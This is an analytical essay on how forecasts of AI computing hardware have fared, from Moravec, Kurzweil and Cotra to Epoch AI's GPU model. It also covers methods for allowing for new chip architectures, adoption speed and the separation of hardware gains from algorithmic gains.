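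Power can limit AI sooner than its price suggests, because new power plants and grid connections take years to build. A developer with a fixed supply of power can do more computing only with more efficient chips. In the very long run, the total supply of energy also sets a limit. According to the summary of *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, chips at the paper's central estimate of the efficiency limit could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations in a year if they used as much energy as the world did in 2021. That is roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

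## How well have forecasts of computing power handled changes of architecture?

Forecasts of when AI will match people often rest on a simpler forecast of how much computing a given amount of money will buy. The forecaster chooses a measure of computing power, fits a curve to past machines and extends it. Since the first of these forecasts, AI has moved from CPUs to GPUs and tensor processors, and from 32-bit numbers to numbers with as few as 4 bits. These changes are large enough to test whether the older curves stayed accurate.

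### The $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that home computers would match the brain's processing power before 2030. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

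Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 computers built since 1900. In 1990, $1,000 bought one MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS by 2030 would take about 27 doublings, or one every 18 months, and he thought performance was already doubling every year.

Moravec's measure assumes a universal computer, though he knew that a specialized one could be much faster at its task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so a universal computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's special chips. For anything other than chess, the machine offered about 1,000 MIPS. He thought universal machines might need ten or more times the resources of specialized ones, but pointed out that researchers can reprogram them when the task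 changes.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, made changes of hardware the center of his argument. He expected each technology to follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and a new technology to take over whenever the old one neared its limit. Integrated circuits were the fifth in his series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He fitted this curve to 49 machines, where y is the year:

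calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula's exponent grows exponentially, so the predicted growth rate keeps rising, from 78% a year in 2000 to about 120% in 2026. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.

$1,000 at the time of these forecasts was worth roughly $2,000 in 2025. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a gaming card, at $1,999 that January. Three of AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9 9950X processors together cost about the same at launch. The table compares their peak speeds with the two targets and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

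| Hardware and measure | Peak per second | Moravec's target | Kurzweil's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three CPUs, instructions | 2.2 trillion | 2% | 0.01% |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit operations | 105 trillion | 105% | 0.5% |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit operations with sparsity | 3,352 trillion | 34 times | 17% |

On the measure Moravec chose, CPUs are well behind his schedule, falling short of his target by a factor of about 45. If a GPU's arithmetic counts, the hardware arrived five years early, but his unit of measurement doesn't describe GPUs.

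Kurzweil missed his target on every measure, although he allowed for specialization. From 2000 onward, his figures count neural network calculations, which he assumed would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, especially on partly analogue chips. That was a fair guess, since Nvidia's B200, though fully digital, does about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, some 130 times its ordinary 32-bit speed. But he was wrong to expect ever-faster growth. In Nordhaus's data, growth slowed from 1945 to 1985 and then jumped. That looks more like uneven periods of growth than a steady acceleration, and Kurzweil was writing during one of the fastest periods.

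Moravec also raised his forecast in the 1990s, because computing costs had begun to fall faster. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he expected ten times that speed at a tenth of the price by about the same date, which is 100 times as much computing per dollar.

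The brain's computing power is more uncertain still. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* cites a later estimate by Joe Carlsmith of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a range that includes both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. At 49% growth a year, closing the gap between those two figures would take 13 years.

### Cotra's price curve

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train AI that would transform the economy. One of her inputs was the number of operations a dollar buys. Rose Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years from 2025, which means 32% more computing per dollar each year. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, she expected the gains to level off about six orders of magnitude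 above the 2020 level. Reaching that level at her rate would take 50 years, so nobody can test the cap yet.

Cotra treated the gain from chips designed for deep learning as a one-time improvement, spread over five to ten years. In the longer run, she allowed for technologies such as optical, three-dimensional, reversible and quantum computing, without saying which would succeed. She considered the hardware figures the least robust in her report, particularly after 2040.

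Her starting point soon needed a larger correction than her growth rate did. She had used Nvidia's V100 as the reference chip, but in 2022 she noted that the A100 was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and developers had raised utilization from a third of peak speed to about half. Together, these corrections multiply to a factor of 6 to 14. Her price trend would account for a factor of only 1.7 over two years.

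Cotra's revised forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs at half its peak 16-bit speed for four years performs 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity and the rest of the server. Blackwell chips offer a little over twice as much by Epoch's measure, which gives some credit for lower precision. Cotra's forecast is about right, though a different assumption about utilization or the chip's lifetime could easily change the result by a factor of two.

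Hadshar compares her inputs with those from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, answered the hardware question. Their median forecast implied 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2024, with the price of computing halving every 4.1 years. At that rate, computing becomes 68 times cheaper over 25 years, compared with about 1,000 times at Cotra's rate.

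Part of the difference comes from the question, which was about the retail price of a widely used processor. The superforecasters therefore had no reason to include discounts or gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision. Some also used old data and unknowingly forecast future prices higher than those already available. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of operations per dollar was higher than both forecasts, and the superforecasters were further off.

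Cotra's dates for transformative AI were off because she underestimated progress in algorithms, not because of hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that she came close on both computing per dollar and spending. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while later data suggest 200%. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. A later model by Tom Davidson, built on hers, gave 2043, or 2030 with Epoch's newer figures.

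### How much room was left for transistors

In 2021 Veedrac, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputed the common view that the end of Moore's law would soon stop AI from scaling. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, despite repeated warnings that it was about to stall. The industry's roadmap allowed for about a billion transistors per square millimeter by 2028, roughly 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs at the time. Epoch AI summarizes Veedrac's estimate as a 20- to 100-fold improvement, depending on whether manufacturers can stack layers of circuits cheaply.

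GPUs have used little of that room so far. The A100 of 2020 has about 66 million transistors per square millimeter, and the B200 of 2024 has roughly 130 million. Reaching a billion by 2028 would take a nearly eightfold increase in four years, and the last doubling alone took four years. The B200 gained at least as much from joining two dies as from higher density.

Veedrac was more accurate about memory. The essay identified DRAM as a more likely short-term obstacle than transistor density. DRAM prices and capacities had stagnated since about 2010, and the HBM shortage has since confirmed the forecast. The essay also called a replacement for DRAM almost inevitable, with carbon-nanotube memory as one candidate, but it gave no date, and AI chips still depend on DRAM.

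### A ceiling for GPUs

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) built the most explicit model of the group for Epoch AI. They asked how fast a GPU could get before its transistors could shrink no further, and measured speed in 32-bit operations without tensor cores. Their data covered 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. From 21 candidate features they kept two, the number of cores and the process size, a manufacturer's label that roughly tracks the size of the transistors. The fitted formula is:

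log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nanometers)

Under one formula for GPU performance, ten times as many cores make a GPU 8.3 times as fast, and a process size ten times smaller makes it 2.5 times as fast. For an H100, which has 16,896 cores and is made on a process called "4N," the formula gives about 52 trillion operations per second, compared with the 67 trillion Nvidia lists.

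The two variables account for 95% of the variation in speed, and core count alone accounts for 93.6%. The close fit is unsurprising, because a GPU's 32-bit peak is its number of cores times its clock speed times two, so the formula nearly restates how manufacturers calculate the figure. The formula also can't account for new kinds of arithmetic unit such as tensor cores, which add operations without adding to the core count.

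To project the formula forward, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave each variable a limit:

1. Process size keeps shrinking until it reaches a limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometers. The lower figure is only slightly larger than a silicon atom. The median date is 2030.
2. Core counts keep rising after that, but only because designers use fewer transistors for each core. The lowest ratio in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning had at least about 2.5 million. The median date for this second limit is 2033.
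3. Speed then stays flat.

In 1,000 runs of this projection with different limits and growth rates, the ceiling was between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second, and GPUs reached it between 2027 and 2035.

The projected ceiling depends heavily on which GPUs the trend line follows. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu projected the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, the ceiling rose to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵, and the dates for reaching it moved to 2032–2044. The two ceilings ought to agree, because both groups of GPUs face the same physical limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged this and put more trust in the projection for the fastest GPUs.

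The forecast has held up well on its own measure. It predicts that the speed of top GPUs will double every 2.69 years. Starting from the RTX 3090's 36 trillion operations per second in September 2020, that rate gives 109 trillion in January 2025, and the RTX 5090 reached 105 trillion. AMD's MI300X, a data-center chip from December 2023, reaches 163 trillion, about twice the trend. It stacks processor dies on top of other dies, a kind of three-dimensional design that the model leaves out. Both chips are already within the forecast's range for the ceiling, but near the bottom, so they don't contradict it.

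### The same chips on two measures

AI developers saw much faster progress than the 32-bit figures suggest. The table compares Nvidia's 32-bit speeds, which exclude tensor cores, with the 16-bit speeds given earlier, which include them from the V100 onward.

| Chip | 32-bit, trillion per second | 16-bit, trillion per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 10.6 | 21 | 2 |
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 125 | 8 |
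| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 1,000 | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | 75 | 2,500 | 33 |

From the P100 to the B200, 32-bit speed rose 28% a year, almost exactly the rate in the model, while 16-bit speed rose 82% a year. The H100 reached 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits in 2022, the year Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published their forecast, so their upper figure was already out of date if read as a limit on AI computing.

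The paper stated these exclusions plainly, so the forecast isn't wrong, but it covers only graphics-style arithmetic, which mattered less and less to AI. Tensor cores were already five years old by then, and including them would have required modeling matrix units and precision as separate variables.

A forecast that doesn't specify numerical precision is even harder to judge. Epoch AI cites a 2022 projection by Intel that chips would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2030. Chips had already reached that speed at 16 bits, but the MI300X was still short of it by a factor of six at 32 bits without matrix units.

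### Peak speed and useful speed

These forecasts mostly rely on peak speed, and the gap between peak and useful speed can change suddenly when designers redesign a chip. Nvidia's RTX 3080 had three times the peak 32-bit speed of the RTX 2080 because circuits that had handled only integers could now do floating-point arithmetic too. It ran games only about 1.65 times as fast. The RTX 3090 has the same design, so the baseline for testing the Epoch forecast includes some speed that few programs could use.

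Cotra did include utilization, but a single figure can't describe all AI work. Training uses a far larger share of the hardware's peak performance than generating text for one user does. If a growing share of AI computing goes to generating text, operations per dollar can match the forecast while the cost per token changes at a different rate.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. An article in Asterisk magazine, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, considers a case in which memory bandwidth limits training. It assumes that a six-month run spends about two and a half months moving data, and that developers would accept at most twice that. If bandwidth kept growing only 30-fold every 20 years, the computing in a training run could grow threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which the article likens to "getting GPT-5 in 2040."

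xAI released Grok 4, trained with over 20 times as much computing as GPT-4, in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month. The memory-limited case, one of several scenarios Asterisk presented, implies growth of 19% a year, while bandwidth per GPU rose 60% a year from the H100 to Rubin. The case also leaves out the fact that every GPU added to a cluster brings its own memory, so total bandwidth grows with the number of chips. Asterisk's more optimistic scenarios allowed for a hundredfold increase or more by 2030.

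### Technologies that were due

Moravec expected that by about 2008 chips would include a growing number of quantum-interference devices, which switch by the interference of electron waves. He thought these devices would take over as manufacturers perfected them, and perhaps speed up progress. He had good reason to trust the industry, which had overcome similar apparent limits in the 1970s with methods that already existed in laboratories. But manufacturers kept improving the ordinary transistor instead, and the new devices never reached mainstream processors.

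Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Stacked circuits did arrive, first in memory and then in processors such as the MI300X, but they have supplemented flat silicon chips without bringing back the growth rates of the 1990s. Choosing between Cotra's halving time and the superforecasters' also depends partly on a guess about new technology, since Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference to how likely each thought it was that something like optical computing would cut prices.

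Replacements for field-effect transistors, the kind in nearly all current chips, tend to be late. According to Epoch AI, this is because companies have spent so much on perfecting these transistors that even a better device would need years of investment to catch up. GPUs and tensor cores avoided that delay because they used the same transistors and factories as the chips they displaced, so Nvidia could add tensor cores to its GPUs in a single generation.

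## How should a forecast allow for a new kind of hardware?

Moravec and Kurzweil included new devices in their forecasts, but the devices arrived late or not at all. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published a forecast that left out tensor cores, and performance on AI arithmetic reached its upper limit that same year. A forecaster today can extend the overall trend regardless of hardware, add up the gains from separate sources until each runs out, or start with a base trend and add an architecture change with a stated probability, size and date.

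### Extending the overall trend

Simple trend lines forecast better than one might expect. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested them on the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, solar panels and many chemicals, making each forecast only from data available at the time. They did not model breaks in the trends, but the errors they measured include the effects of breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make such forecasts useless.

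In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m past changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

A forecast's error comes from future shocks and from error in the estimated rate. With five past changes and a five-year horizon, the two contribute equally to the expected squared error, so an interval that allows only for error in the rate would account for only half of it.

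The method works best when the data cover several past hardware changes and those changes resemble future ones. With a short record, the result depends heavily on the starting date. In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Over five years, it would grow 1.3-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second.

A trend also needs a stable unit. Farmer and Lafond contrast electricity, which people can price per kilowatt-hour in any decade, with television sets, whose quality has changed greatly. An operation on an AI chip is more like a television set, because its precision has dropped from 32 bits to as few as 4.

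Some forecasters predict cost from cumulative production instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 comparison of the two methods, found that forecasts based on production do only slightly better, and that both methods usually err in the same direction. Using production instead of time therefore offers little protection against a break in the trend.

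### Adding up the gains that remain

The second method suits a mature design whose engineers can say where past gains came from and how much more each source can give. For Nvidia's GPUs, removing all the remaining instruction overhead would increase speed per unit of chip area by a factor of 1.19. If transistor density keeps doubling every four years, as it did between the A100 and the B200, it would contribute a factor of 2.4 over five years. The combined gain would be a factor of 2.8, or 11 if networks can also use 1-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones. The gain per dollar would also depend on manufacturing costs and profit margins.

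Such a list shows which assumptions matter, but it leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) cites Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figure of up to 100 billion transistors on a 5-nanometer chip, not all of them usable because of heat and power limits. That figure was about right for a single die, but Nvidia exceeded it in the B200 by joining two dies with 104 billion transistors each.

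Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, overestimated the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's Rubin GPU and underestimated its gain at 4 bits. Dean expected Rubin to improve on the B200 by a factor of 1.2 from a larger die, 1.7 from a better manufacturing process and 1.1 from other changes. He projected about 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but Rubin reaches 4,000 trillion. At 4 bits, Rubin's peak is 3.5 to 5 times that of the B200, more than the three factors combined.

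### A trend plus a dated change

Dean used the third method for the average AI chip. He extended a trend of 35% annual growth in performance per unit of chip area, which would make the average chip of 2027 about 2.2 times as good as an H100. He then raised the figure to 2.4, mostly because he expected a wave of chips specialized for inference. That adds 9%, or about three and a half months of growth at the trend rate.

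Readers who doubt the inference chips can remove them from the forecast and keep the rest. But Dean gives no probability for them, so the 9% could represent a small gain he was sure of or a large one he thought unlikely.

The third method is best for a specific technology that already works but has few buyers. But the probability, size and date are all judgments, so a forecaster can choose them to get almost any answer. The method also adds only a single factor, so it misses any change in the growth rate. The Next Platform reports Thompson and Spanuth's finding that supercomputers with specialized processors improved their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as those without. Some of that difference may come from the switch itself, which can happen only once.

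Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, want to replace the single trend with a separate model for each architecture, based on its bottlenecks, such as SRAM density for Groq and the manufacture of wafer-sized connections for Cerebras. Separate models would help explain why a design is advancing or has stalled, but most new designs have too short a record to estimate a growth rate. They also expect GPUs to remain dominant until 2028, so they accept that a single trend may cause only small errors until then.

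Many forecasts don't allow for unexpected changes in hardware. For example, when Epoch AI projected how many large AI models developers will train, it varied investment and the number of models across three scenarios but used the same hardware price-performance in each.

### A five-year forecast

Take performance per dollar as the quantity to forecast and Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year as the base. Over five years:

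1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3

Annual rates of 36% and 66%, the ends of Epoch's 90% interval, give five-year improvements of 4.7 and 12.6 times. This range reflects only uncertainty about the fitted rate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year. Their fitted line implies that a technology improving by 49% a year has yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.32 in natural logarithms. Even if the forecaster knew the average rate exactly, five years of such shocks would give a 90% range of about 2.2 to 24 times. With the smaller shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, the range would be 3 to 18 times.

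Now suppose that a new chip can take over half the work and does it 20 times as cheaply as the GPUs sold at that time. Half the work here means the tasks that would otherwise take half the chip budget. By Amdahl's law, the total gain is:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/20) ≈ 1.9

The trend alone, at 49% a year, would take ln(1.9) / ln(1.49), or 1.6 years, to deliver the same 1.9-fold gain. If the new chip arrives within the five years, the forecast rises from 7.3 to 14 times. The table gives the extra gain for other assumptions.

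| Share of work | 2 times better | 5 times better | 20 times better | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

When the chip does half the work, raising its speed advantage from 20-fold to 100-fold increases the total gain by only 4%. Raising its share of the work from 50% to 90% at a 20-fold advantage makes the total gain 3.6 times as large. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort estimating how much of the work the chip can do than how fast it does that work.

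The share of work is easy to confuse with the share of spending. In the example, the new chip does half the work but takes only 4.8% of the reduced budget because it is much cheaper to use. If buyers spent half their budget on it, average performance per dollar would rise 10.5-fold, but they would do that only if far more of their work suited it.

The comparison date matters too. If the chip is 20 times as good as today's GPUs and nobody improves it, while GPUs become 7.3 times as good over five years, its advantage will shrink to 20/7.3, or 2.7 times. If the chip does half the work, the total gain will then be 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

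If the forecaster gives the new chip a 20% chance of arriving in time, the central value has an 80% chance of being 7.3 and a 20% chance of being 14. The forecaster should report both values, because the weighted average of 8.7 describes neither outcome. Both lie well within the range of 2.2 to 24, so ordinary uncertainty about the trend matters more than this chip. A chip that took over 90% of the work would bring the total to about 51 times, well outside the range.

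### Three years of development

Chip projects lose ground while engineers work on them, as the erosion formula for the neural chips of the 1990s showed. If GPUs improve by 49% a year, a chip that takes three years to develop has to start out this far ahead just to be level at launch:

1.49³ ≈ 3.3

A design with a projected 20-fold advantage over today's GPUs would have a sixfold advantage over the GPUs available when it launches. If the design didn't improve further, GPUs would catch up four and a half years after launch.

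A design cycle of 18 months cuts the required head start to 1.8 times. Shafiq and Biewer report that Google's chief scientist expects AI to shorten the cycle from about 18 months to weeks. Nvidia's chief scientist has said that one AI tool adapts the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process overnight, a job that used to take eight people about ten months. Faster design would make specialized chips less risky, but GPU makers have the same tools and could use them to improve GPUs faster.

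The workload also changes while a chip is being developed. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* that neural networks grow by a factor of 1.5 each year. At that rate, a typical network would be 3.4 times as large at the end of a three-year project as at the start. If the chip keeps all its weights in on-chip memory, holding that network would take 3.4 times as many chips, even if the design met every target.

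### Which quantity to forecast

Performance per dollar of chips is a reasonable starting point, but few decisions depend on it directly.

| Question | Quantity to forecast | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| How large a training run can a developer afford? | Useful operations per dollar | Precision, utilization, links between chips |
| How cheaply can a company run a model? | Tokens per dollar at a set speed per user | Memory bandwidth and capacity, batch size |
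| How much AI can a fixed power supply run? | Tokens or useful operations per joule | Servers, networking and cooling |
| What will a finished task cost? | Dollars per task at a set quality | Hardware, electricity, tokens per task |

For training, the largest correction is usually for utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Shafiq and Biewer put it at 35% to 50% for well-optimized work and as low as 10% to 20% for other work. Two chips with the same peak speed and price can therefore differ up to fivefold in useful operations per dollar.

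Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates the time for each stage of inference with the same formula as the roofline model. Dean simplified further and measured inference capacity by memory bandwidth alone. Bandwidth is a better guide to text generation than peak operations, but it can mislead when designs differ. By Dean's estimates of price and performance, a Cerebras wafer offers about 90 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100, but less than a hundredth as much memory per dollar. A forecaster who used only one of these figures would either expect the wafer to replace GPUs or dismiss it. Tokens per dollar on a named model, with a stated context length and speed, reflects both bandwidth and memory capacity.

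A forecast can miss a new design if it tracks the wrong quantity. A forecast of HBM bandwidth counts Groq's chips as zero, though each reads its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second. Shafiq and Biewer note that US export controls also use DRAM bandwidth, so a rule or forecast based on it needs a second measure for chips that keep their weights elsewhere.

### When buyers switch

A new chip generation from the leading maker can capture most AI chip spending within a year. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's B300 already brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%.

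Google's TPU v6e offered more than twice as much performance per dollar by the same measure, yet its share of spending peaked at about 6%. The measure overstates the TPU's advantage because it uses Google's cost rather than a market price. Blackwell also ran existing GPU software, and any permitted customer could buy it. Google only recently began to sell TPUs directly to other companies, about ten years after it deployed the first one.

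TPUs were important despite their low share of spending. In the second quarter of 2025, the v6e accounted for 6% of spending but about 19% of the computing performance sold. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

To estimate when a new design will be adopted, a forecaster can start with the date when customers will be able to run their existing models on the chip without rewriting them, which may come years after the first demonstration. Google's engineers found it more important for a new TPU to work with the same compiler than to run old machine code unchanged. A chip can therefore differ greatly from its predecessor inside and still be easy to adopt, provided its maker keeps improving the compiler.

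The next date in the forecast depends on factory capacity. Dean estimated in 2025 that limits on HBM and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors to memory, would hold growth in chip production to 65% a year. He expected the supply of processed wafers to become the tighter limit after 2027 and to slow growth to about 25% a year. An SRAM chip avoids the HBM shortage, but it needs more wafers to hold the same model, so its supply advantage could shrink after 2027. If the new hardware doesn't fit existing data centers, construction adds to the delay. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

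Spending data then show how far adoption has gone. In the five-year example, the new chip needs 4.8% of spending to do half the work. Suppose it has 1% now and total spending grows by 56% a year, as it did between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. If sales of the new chip double each year, the time to reach 4.8% is:

ln(4.8) / ln(2/1.56) ≈ 6.3 years

If sales triple each year, it takes 2.4 years. Sales of a new chip with 1% of the market thus have to grow much faster than the market to matter within five years.

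One large order could help a new kind of hardware become widely used sooner, because five companies own 71% of AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's data on Google's TPUs begin only in 2023, so an apparent fall in Nvidia's share around that year could reflect better coverage rather than a change in the hardware companies used.

### Counting a change twice

A past trend already includes the architecture changes that happened while people collected the data. Without the 4.2-fold jump from tensor cores, the trend from Nvidia's P100 to the GB300 falls from 49% to 27% a year, or 3.3 times over five years. One more jump of that size would bring the total to:

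3.3 × 4.2 ≈ 14

Adding the same jump to the 49% trend would give 31 times, but the 49% rate already includes such jumps at their past pace of one every nine years. At that pace, five years would contain five-ninths of a jump on average, and 3.3 × 4.2^(5/9) gives 7.3, the same as the trend.

Forecasters who use the full trend should therefore add a jump for a new chip only if they expect more architectural change than in the past. Those who expect the usual amount can use either the full trend alone or the lower base rate plus a jump for the new chip. The same applies to Blackwell, which accounts for most of the growth in Epoch's shorter series.

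A forecast should treat lower precision separately, because Epoch's measure doesn't rise when a chipmaker doubles speed by halving precision. A forecaster interested in operations per second can add that gain to the trend without counting it twice, as long as neural networks still work at the lower precision.

### Separating chips from algorithms

The price of running an AI model falls because of better chips, better algorithms and thinner profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the three. They combined test results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation:

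log(price of running the test) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast the price of a given score changes. The analysis includes only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, since a buyer has little reason to choose the others.

They then looked at open-weight models alone. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Finally, they divided the yearly price decline by the decline in hardware prices. The table shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

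| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price decline, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Price decline, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder, credited to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Hardware accounts for about a fifth of the total price decline on GPQA-Diamond, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for algorithms has a wide 90% interval, 1.5 to 6.8, and depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced.

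The hardware figure comes from reading Rahman's 2024 estimate as a price decline of 30% a year, which equals a 43% annual gain in performance per dollar. Rahman's title gives the gain in performance per dollar as 30%, which would raise the remainder for GPQA-Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. Epoch's newer rate of 49% would lower it to 3.1. Both changes are small compared with the width of the interval.

A new kind of hardware could cause a larger error, because the remainder includes every gain that the hardware figure misses. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price from any provider, including Cerebras. If a new chip halved the price of tokens in one year while the hardware figure still followed GPUs, algorithms would appear to improve 6.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold. A forecaster who projected that rate and then added the new chip's benefit would count it twice. To avoid this, the hardware figure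 has to cover the chips that produced the tokens.

The two kinds of progress also depend on each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2-fold estimate half the weight in a combined measure of efficiency and divides the rest among three other estimates. One of these covers a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, in which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Cheaper chips may therefore make some algorithms more valuable by letting developers train larger models, and dividing one rate by another doesn't account for that effect.

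### What should change the forecast

A vendor's announcement should usually change a forecast little, because companies whose chips later fail make similar claims. Stevens (2026), in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*, reports on Titania, a new in-memory design from Axelera. An Axelera executive said in a broadcast interview that a 6-kilowatt server with these chips would perform like leading data-center GPUs. A forecaster should look for test results before deciding whether to add a new branch to the forecast.

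An independent benchmark deserves more weight, and forecasters can use Bayes' rule to decide how much. Suppose a chip has a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4. If a good result is three times as likely for a chip that will succeed as for one that will fail, the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%. The test should use a current model and report the precision, the number of users, the speed for each user and the power use of the whole system. NorthPole's lead over the H100, for example, fell from 73 times to nine times when the GPU served 16 users instead of one.

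A benchmark mainly improves the estimate of the chip's advantage. A frontier model trained on the new hardware would be better evidence of the share of work it can take over. Training at that scale requires frequent changes to the weights, fast links among thousands of chips, and software that runs reliably for months. For inference-only chips, the equivalent evidence is a leading developer serving its main model on them at scale. OpenAI's use of Cerebras hardware for a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol is a step in that direction. Shafiq and Biewer also cite a May 2026 report that Anthropic was in talks to buy SRAM-based chips from Fractile, but talks are weaker evidence than chips in use.

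The first estimate of the new design's growth rate comes from comparing two successive generations. Suppose a chip starts with a 20-fold lead over GPUs in performance per dollar, and its successor, two years later, offers 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as the first chip. That is growth of 22% a year. If GPUs improve by 49% a year, the lead would last about 15 years, compared with seven and a half if the new design did not improve at all. If the successor offered 2.2 times as much, the lead would not shrink.

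Annual growth depends on the time between generations as well as the gain from each one. According to TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*, the second, third and fourth TPUs each came a year after the one before, while the fifth appeared to come three years after the fourth. A doubling in one year is 100% growth, but a doubling over three years is only 26% a year, which is slower than the GPU trend.
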